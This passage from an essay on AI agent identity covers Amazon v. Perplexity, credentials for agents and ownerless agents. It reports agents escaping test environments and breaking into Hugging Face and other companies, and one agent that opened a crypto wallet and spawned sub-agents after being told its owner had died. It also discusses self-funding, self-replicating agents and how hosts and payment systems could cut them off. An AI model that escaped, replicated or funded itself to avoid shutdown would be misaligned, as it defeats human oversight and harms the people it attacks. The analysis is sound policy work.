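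A verified principal is enough to make an open-weight agent legitimate for small, capped transactions, even though the principal or the model may not be what it seems. Access that could cause losses far beyond anyone's ability to pay requires more than verification, even when the principal is who they claim to be.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop can know whose agent is visiting and still block it. Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep out other companies' shopping agents, even though it has its customers' names, addresses and card numbers and can close their accounts. By the argument above, that is enough for it to admit their agents.

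The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reports that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in 2025, accusing it of concealing its shopping agents after Amazon had asked it to remove them. The dispute concerns the assistant in Perplexity's Comet web browser, which can shop through a customer's own Amazon account. Amazon relied partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against unauthorized access to computers.

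Amazon won at first, when a federal judge barred the assistant from its site in March 2026. According to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*, she found strong evidence that the assistant entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concluded that a user's permission might not be enough if the website objects.

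On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the customers, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

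The ruling is narrow. The judges said they weren't creating a new legal regime for agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On December 1, a judge narrowed that complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

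As of early December, a customer's permission has been enough to defeat the hacking claim against Comet's maker at the preliminary stage, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to give the agent access.

The ruling is mixed news for Alice. It fits the idea that the person who gives the order should answer for it. ZwillGen, a law firm, takes it to suggest that a developer isn't automatically responsible for an agent's activity, even if it built the agent. The developer of Alice's model did less, only releasing a file. But if the developer didn't access the ticket site, Alice did. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's article whether Amazon could now bring claims against users instead. Alice is the customer, the operator and the account holder, so a site whose terms prohibit agents could bring its claims against her without looking for another defendant.

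Goldman also recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 court win against RMG, which supplied software that brokers used to buy scarce tickets. As he understands the unclear facts, RMG kept helping brokers after supplying the software, for example by relaying their requests through its own internet addresses to reduce blocking. Courts may therefore look closely at how much a software provider does for its users. If the remaining claims against Perplexity depend on work done by its own servers, self-hosted agents would be legally safer, because their requests come from the user's machine.

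### What got agents in, and what didn't

A developer's backing may not get an agent onto a site either. Amazon blocked Muse even though Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, stands behind it. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Meta never said Muse would visit the store, that the agent doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already stated that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages, which is more a commercial complaint than a safety one. A better credential might assure Amazon of who sent the agent, but it wouldn't change Amazon's interest in selling through its own pages and shopping tools.

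Amazon's robots.txt, a file that lists which pages visiting software may fetch, allows unknown agents more access than well-known ones. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) examined the file on September 22, when it barred 99 named agents from the whole site. Software that Amazon hasn't named falls under general rules, which allow product pages but exclude the cart, sign-in and account pages. Under those rules, Alice's agent could compare prices but not buy anything. The file can't enforce its rules, and Amazon's terms also apply.

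Exa and Browserbase, by contrast, give any agent, including a self-hosted one, better treatment if it has a verified human behind it, though little is at stake. Ticketmaster already has a direct connection to Muse, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. Meta can arrange such connections with large sites, but Alice can't, so a credential that any site can check would be more useful to her than to Meta.

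### New gatekeepers

If a ticket seller does accept verified owners, Alice needs an issuer that the seller trusts. She no longer needs a model developer's approval, but several other companies could refuse her:

- An identity issuer could reject her documents or withdraw her credential.
- A login provider could decline to register her agent, or could restrict logins to software it has reviewed.
- A card network could tell shops to accept agent payments only from agents on its own list.
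- A content-delivery company such as Cloudflare could block her agent before its request reached the seller. A small ticket site would probably leave the default settings alone and never know that it had turned her away.

This is still an improvement in one respect, because an issuer that checks Alice's passport has no reason to care which model she runs. But it could also concentrate power. If every site relied on one issuer, losing its credential would shut all of Alice's agents out of every site, whereas if a model vendor closes her account, she can use another model.

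Model developers could also become issuers. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could grow out of single sign-on, since people already use Google accounts to sign in to many other companies' websites. Google also makes AI models, and World, the largest proof-of-personhood issuer, shares a founder with OpenAI. If one of these companies became the standard issuer, Alice would again depend on a business with an interest in which model she used.

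### People without documents and people who need anonymity

How much these checks harm someone without accepted identity documents depends on whether they can do the same thing another way. A refugee whose passport has expired can't bind an agent to their identity, but can still buy a concert ticket by hand if the seller keeps a normal checkout page. The exclusion becomes serious if sites stop maintaining pages for people or serve agents first. It would also be serious for a blind customer who relies on an agent because the checkout page doesn't work with a screen reader.

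People with valid identity documents may still need anonymity. A nurse might send an agent to find out how to report her hospital for fraud, or a woman might use one to look for a shelter where her husband won't find her. Neither task requires a name, and a record linking either woman to her search could do great harm if it leaked. Chan and colleagues add that people express fewer new ideas when they think someone might identify them.

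*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* reports that the leading vendors of systems for managing agents treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline.

### Ways to reduce the costs

Supporters of binding have some good answers to these worries, such as having several competing issuers so that no single refusal is final. TRUSTe's history suggests, however, that issuers may compete for customers by being lenient. The web's certificate system offers a partial remedy. Many organizations issue the certificates that secure websites, and browser makers stop accepting certificates from issuers that do poor checks, as they did with Symantec's in 2018. Ticket sellers could likewise drop any issuer whose customers cheated them too often. But a small seller won't see enough fraud to judge issuers, so it would have to follow someone else's list, and whoever kept that list would become a gatekeeper too.

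Another answer is to hide the owner's identity but keep it recoverable, as in China's system or a threshold scheme. Chan and colleagues compare this with internet providers, which can identify their customers in a criminal investigation. Most people already accept that arrangement. Hiding the owner's identity this way would protect the nurse from the websites her agent visits, and probably from her employer. It wouldn't protect a dissident from a government that can order the identity revealed, and it wouldn't help people without documents.

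The best approach is to check identity only when an agent does something consequential. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* uses the term *accountability surface* for the set of actions that leave an identity record. A system could record nothing, or it could require a proof once per session, call or message. More frequent proofs make it easier to show which agent did what, but let a service link more of that agent's activity over time.

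At the ticket site, Alice's agent could look at the seat map anonymously and present its credential only at checkout. The nurse's agent could read a regulator's website without a credential. An agent could compare prices for a refugee, who would then press the "buy" button himself.

Anonymous reading can cause harm, because ten thousand agents refreshing a seat map could slow the site for everyone. Limiting requests prevents most of this. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which a service could slow or close in an emergency without shutting out human customers. Reading some information, such as patient records, can itself be harmful, so a service should decide which actions to allow anonymously by how much harm they can do, not by whether they change anything.

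### Browsing, buying and high-risk access

Whether a verified principal makes Alice's agent legitimate therefore depends on what the agent wants to do.

| | Browsing | Buying | High-risk access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Reading a public seat map | Ordering two tickets for $148 | Reading patient records or running code on a company's servers |
| Likely worst harm | A slow website or copied content | A loss that the seller can cap | Large losses, some of them irreversible |
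| What the service should ask for | A limit on requests, but no identity | A recoverable identity, a narrow delegation token, and cleared payment or a deposit | A named principal, insurance, independent testing, proof that the tested software is running, and human approval of irreversible steps |
| Is a verified principal enough? | It isn't necessary | Usually, together with those limits | No |
| Must the model's developer approve? | No | No | No, but somebody competent has to test the agent |

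The checks a seller needs depend on the purchase. A seller with scarce tickets also has to tell whether its buyers are different people, so it needs proof of personhood or something similar. An order for $50,000 of stock deserves more checks than one for $148.

A hobbyist like Alice will rarely be able to afford the testing needed for high-risk access. A hospital could, and it might run an open-weight model on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building. It would then be both the principal and the service, and would have strong reasons to test thoroughly.

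Open weights have an advantage for testing. A downloaded model stays the same until its operator changes it, so a vendor's update can't invalidate earlier tests. An independent tester can also examine the weights without asking the developer.

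## Agents with no owner

A ticket seller can rely on verified principals only if the agents it deals with have principals. An agent is ownerless if no identifiable person or organization currently directs it or answers for it. If Alice stops instructing her agent but a court could still make her pay for the damage it does, the agent still has an owner because she answers for it.

An agent can lose its owner, or appear to, in four ways. The owner may abandon it, it may escape from its operator, somebody may release it to fund itself, or the owner may be hiding.

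### Abandoned, escaped, released or hidden

An agent could be abandoned through simple neglect. Suppose Alice has an agent on her server that checks concert ticket prices. If she loses interest in concerts and forgets about the server, the agent could keep running while her bank automatically pays the electricity bill. Well-documented cases are hard to find, perhaps because nobody notices such agents.

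The closest case to an agent with no owner is a staged test described in OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*. A developer who posts as Vechen told several AI models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. One of them, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, checked the bank balance and the date its AI subscription would run out. It then opened a cryptocurrency wallet, started about 40 sub-agents and entered online contests, winning about $5 in 30 hours. All of this comes from Vechen's own account. He had connected the model to software he designed to let an agent set its own schedule and rewrite its own code. He was also alive and watching, so the agent had an owner throughout.

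Escapes are better documented. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July had left its test environment, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude models breached three real companies during evaluations. The operators are known in both cases, so these agents were ownerless only in that nobody was directing the break-ins. The victims still face a legal difficulty, because computer-misuse laws are written for human intruders who act with intent. The developer might be liable under negligence or product liability law, but only if a court treats the agent as a foreseeable risk or a defective product.

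Some people release agents on purpose. The open-source project *Automaton* is billed as the first AI that can earn its own existence "without needing a human". Its tagline, according to COAI Research's *Position*, is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with the project's founder, reports that thousands of agents are already running, though this figure seems to rest on his word.

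Whether a released agent is really ownerless depends partly on who gets the money it earns. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three arrangements: each copy of an agent can keep its own earnings, in which case the developer may drop out altogether; the copies can share a wallet with the developer; or they can pay the developer part of their surplus. The researchers expect the last two to appear first, because they give the developer a reason to build the agent. Many agents advertised as independent will therefore probably have somebody who profits from them, and a court could reasonably start with that person.

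An agent whose owner hides only looks ownerless. The suspected Chinese state-sponsored group behind the Claude Code attacks directed its agents but had good reason to hide its identity. Carol's problem in such a case is finding the owner, as it was with the instigator behind a straw principal.

### Whether agents can support themselves

An agent that nobody pays for will stop when the money runs out, unless it can earn its keep. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence:

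1. A person supplies the agent's accounts, money and computing power, and can stop it by withdrawing them.
2. The agent earns at least as much as it spends, but it still runs on one host, which can shut it down.
3. The agent starts copies of itself on other hosts, so that shutting down one copy doesn't end it.
4. The agent also revises its own strategies and code when conditions change.

To reach level 2, an agent has to satisfy

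*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*,

where *E*[*R*] is its expected revenue over some period and *C* is what it spends over the same period on model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

The reported earnings are small. Qu and colleagues cite an agent whose builder says it published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour. They also cite an operating cost of about $1 an hour for a model from MiniMax under certain configurations. An agent with those earnings and that cost would roughly break even. Vechen's agent made 17 cents an hour while running 40 sub-agents.

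The agents on iLands, a platform where each agent has a budget that shrinks as it works, show how hard it is to find customers. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than a dozen emailed the news site Futurism in six weeks to ask for money or paid work. One, called Yun, reported no orders in 26 days.

Another agent, Pip, did better. It wrote to Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who studies machine minds, and he paid it $50 for a two-page text about itself, according to SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat*. Few other people would probably buy such a text. These agents aren't ownerless, because a company runs their platform. When an agent's budget runs out, the platform pauses the agent and keeps its memory until somebody tops up the budget.

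More general evidence points the same way. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance jobs, one of the best agents completed only 2.5 percent of them to a professional standard. Agents have improved a good deal since then, and an agent doesn't need to be good at most jobs if it can find one that pays. TBPN Digest reports that *Automaton*'s agents drain $1,000 of server credits within minutes, but this doesn't show that they can earn money.

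Level 3 also requires the agent to start new copies faster than hosts shut old ones down. Copies cost money, so this depends on profit too. Suppose a new copy costs $20 to set up and each existing copy makes $10 a month in profit. Ten copies can then pay for five more each month, so the group shrinks if hosts shut down six. A group that only breaks even can't replace any.

The evidence that agents can copy themselves without help is mixed. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated it "speculative", their lowest grade, because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), frontier agents have already attempted to copy themselves in controlled tests. These tests don't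 show that an agent could pay for the copies, or keep them running while hosts tried to remove them.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a self-funding network of server agents. A person starts one agent, and the network that grows from it has to survive by renting more servers with its own earnings. The researchers ran the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server-rental market, where nobody was trying to remove it.

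Agents can earn a little money and may be able to copy themselves, but public evidence doesn't show an agent doing both for long without human help. Qu and colleagues accept that the evidence is limited but still expect such agents soon. Their expectation seems reasonable, since running costs are falling and an agent has to be profitable at only one thing.

### What a credential does in each case

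An abandoned agent keeps its credentials until they expire. If Alice forgets about her agent just after approving its one-hour token, it can keep buying tickets for at most an hour. A three-month passport would last much longer.

Expiry helps only if Alice herself has to renew the credential. OAuth has refresh tokens, which let software obtain a new access token without asking the user again. This is convenient for a working agent, but an abandoned agent could also keep renewing its access. An issuer could prevent this by requiring Alice to confirm periodically on her phone that she still answers for the agent. If she had to confirm every 90 days and abandoned the agent at a random moment, its credentials would last another 45 days on average. Monthly confirmation would cut that to about 15 days.

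If owners had to confirm each agent every month, somebody with 50 agents would have 600 confirmations a year and would soon stop reading them. A single monthly confirmation for all 50 would be less tiresome and would show if the owner had died, but not if she had forgotten one of the agents. Companies have a similar problem when an employee leaves, and have to decide whether the credentials of that employee's agents should lapse, pass to a colleague or wait for fresh approval.

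An agent can keep running after its credential lapses, and it can still use any service that doesn't require one. Alice should remain responsible for the agent after the lapse, because otherwise she could escape liability by not renewing the credential.

An escaped agent may take its private key with it and keep signing requests as Alice's agent. She can revoke its credentials, subject to the usual delays, but only after she notices the escape. A key that can't leave Alice's hardware is better protection. Google Cloud does something similar by tying an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, so they don't work elsewhere.

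An escaped agent that keeps using Alice's credentials is easier for its victims to deal with than one that discards them, because they can trace it to her. Requiring credentials also doesn't stop an agent that breaks in, as the intruder at Hugging Face did when it got into the company's systems without requesting access.

A self-funding agent can trade with services that don't check for an owner, or with people willing to let it use their names. Qu and colleagues mention a platform where agents already hire people to do physical tasks. An agent with money could presumably also hire someone to pose as its owner (a straw principal), and every service would then treat it as owned.

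### Refusing agents without credentials

Credential schemes bind only those who enrol. Binding is voluntary even in China, and a maker who wants no owner on record won't apply for a credential for their agent. Any protection therefore has to come from services that refuse agents without credentials. Whether refusing them makes sense depends on how many honest agents have enrolled.

Suppose a service meets 10,000 agents and 100 of them are harmful, 90 without credentials and 10 with them. The table compares the case where 80 percent of honest agents also lack credentials with the case where only 5 percent do.

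| | 80% of honest agents lack credentials | 5% of honest agents lack credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents without credentials | 7,920 | 495 |
| Harmful agents without credentials | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that an agent without credentials is harmful | 1.1% | 15.4% |
| Honest agents refused for each harmful one | 88 | 5.5 |

A missing credential is almost no evidence of dishonesty when most honest agents haven't enrolled, because only 1.1 percent of agents without credentials are dishonest, barely above the average for all agents. It becomes useful evidence once nearly all honest agents have enrolled, although about 85 percent of the agents without credentials are still honest.

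Services differ in when they start to gain from refusing agents without credentials. The ticket seller could accept a failure rate of up to 8.1 percent. If harmful agents always place bad orders and honest ones always place good orders, the seller gains by admitting agents without credentials until only about 10 percent of honest agents lack them. But honest owners have little reason to enrol while sellers admit everybody, so without outside intervention the seller and its customers could stay in the first column indefinitely.

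Services with more to lose will refuse agents without credentials much sooner. The company with the customer records could accept a failure rate of only about 0.1 percent, so it should turn these agents away even in the first column. It can't rely on credentials alone, because 0.5 percent of the agents with credentials in that column are harmful. Companies like this could start the move to general enrolment, as could a law or small perks like those Exa offers verified agents.

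The example assumes that the owners of harmful agents don't respond to refusals. If refusal became common, more of them would pay for straw principals. Suppose half of the harmful agents obtained credentials, while only 5 percent of honest agents lacked them. Harmful agents would make up 9.2 percent of those without credentials, and 50 harmful agents would get in instead of 10.

Most of these harmful agents would probably have owners, such as ticket touts. A ticket seller that refuses an agent without credentials doesn't learn whether the agent has an owner, but it doesn't need to know that to sell tickets.

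### Giving an untraceable agent an owner

If nobody can find an agent's owner, the law could assign it a new one. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, suggests using two old rules of property law. Under *accession*, whoever owns a thing also owns what is closely connected to it, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Under *first possession*, an unowned thing, such as a wild animal, belongs to whoever takes control of it first.

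Accession deals with agents that other agents create. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent produced without instructions. Fagan disagrees. In his example, a company called Parent builds an AI to find gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the AI sets up a second business that sells medical software based on its discoveries. Fagan would give that business to Parent, because companies would invest less in such tools if they could lose what the tools produced. He adds that courts could hold Parent strictly liable for harm the business causes. By the same reasoning, Alice would own any agent her agent created and would answer for it, if someone could trace it to her.

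Fagan imagines three ways an agent could end up with no traceable owner: an owner loses an agent that carries no identifying information, an agent creates another agent without such information, or somebody designs an agent to be untraceable. Fagan would then assign ownership based on where the agent runs. If it runs on a private server, the server's owner would usually become the agent's owner, because they can switch the machine off. A cloud company such as Amazon would not, because it did nothing to attract the agent and doesn't control it. In that case, the first person to gain decrypted access would become the owner.

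Sometimes capturing an agent would cost more than the agent was worth. If unlocking one cost $5,000 and a new owner could make only $2,000 from it, nobody would bother without a bounty of at least $3,000. Fagan would let governments or charities pay such bounties, including for malicious agents. He sees no advantage in declaring the state the owner of all stray agents, because the state would still have to capture them and, without rivals, would have little reason to hurry.

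The rule works much better for profitable ownerless agents than for dangerous ones. Fagan is partly concerned with tax, since a service that nobody owns could avoid tax and undercut competitors who pay it. A new owner solves that problem from then on. But nobody will capture the agent that cheated Carol if the law makes him pay its debts, and if the law doesn't, Carol gets nothing. The original owner could even capture his own agent and start again with a clean record.

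Unlike a wild animal, a software agent can also be caught by several people at once. If it has copies on 20 servers, capturing one leaves 19 running. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, there may be little worth capturing except its money, accounts and stored data, because anyone can download the model for free.

First possession would also require a change in US law, which prohibits breaking into other people's cloud accounts. Fagan acknowledges this and suggests legalizing the capture of untraceable AI. Someone who broke into an account and took an agent could then claim that he hadn't known who owned it.

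Other proposals would assign responsibility before anything went wrong. An A-corp, for example, would have a known human owner from the start. *How to Count AIs* expects AIs to hold their money and computing power through these companies, which would give them a reason to operate inside one. That reason is weaker for an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, because anyone with the key can spend the money, regardless of who legally owns it.

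Qu and colleagues consider giving an agent limited legal personality, so that victims could sue it and regulators could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They worry that people would use such an agent to shield themselves from liability, so they would also hold liable anyone who materially helped to deploy it or profited from it. Fagan objects that an agent with its own legal personality could create untraceable agents to work for it. These would seem independent, so the first agent could avoid liability for their actions, and they could secretly pass their earnings back to it untaxed.

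US company law may already allow a company run by a program to have no owner. Fagan describes how a person could form a limited liability company, commit it to following a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. Under a model statute on which states base their laws, such a company would dissolve after 90 days without members, but he doubts that this rule is mandatory. New York allows 180 days, or another period set by the company's agreement. Legislators who want every agent to have an owner could start by closing this gap.

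### Cutting off computing power and money

An agent that ignores credentials and property law still has to run on a computer. *How to Count AIs* points out that no AI can pursue any goal without computing power. Companies that rent out servers could verify their customers and periodically ask them to confirm that they are still there. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental. These checks would apply to everyone who rents a server, though most customers already give a name and a bank card.

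The researchers doubt that central control can do more than make self-sovereign agents rarer, because an agent can move to another provider or country. But by their own condition, a group of copies dies out if hosts shut copies down faster than the group can replace them, so hosts don't have to catch every copy. Somebody could always release another agent, and the researchers rightly point out that a few such agents could do a lot of harm, as a few botnets have.

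Payments offer another way to intervene. According to Qu and colleagues, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level. But an agent still has to spend its money somewhere, and a host that accepts payments only from verified customers won't take it. The companies that issue the main stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar, can also freeze the tokens at a given address, though Bitcoin has no issuer to do this. Qu and colleagues want the law to let the authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds. Seizure would be more useful to Carol than a shutdown, because it might leave $150 for her to claim.

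Vechen tried this sort of control at the end of his test. He wrote that he had cut off the agent's internet connection, its Google Cloud access and the site where it earned money, and that "none of it worked". OhmyNews takes this to mean that the agent stopped, but the English could equally mean that it kept going. Either way, the agent relied on a Google model, so Google could have cut off its access to that model by closing the account.

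An agent built on an open-weight model has no such account. For the largest models, the host is a good substitute, because few people own the hardware these models need, so whoever runs one usually has to rent it. Smaller models run on a home computer with a good graphics card, where there is no host to check anything. Epoch AI estimates that such models catch up with the frontier within a year, which suggests that checks on rented servers will cover a shrinking share of capable agents.

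A home computer at least has an owner who can unplug it, but she may not know the agent is there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release agents that spread from one machine to the next, as malware already does. The owner of an infected computer would be a victim rather than the agent's principal, so a rule that made her responsible for whatever ran on her machine would punish the wrong person. She can protect herself with ordinary computer security, such as installing updates before an agent finds the flaws they fix.
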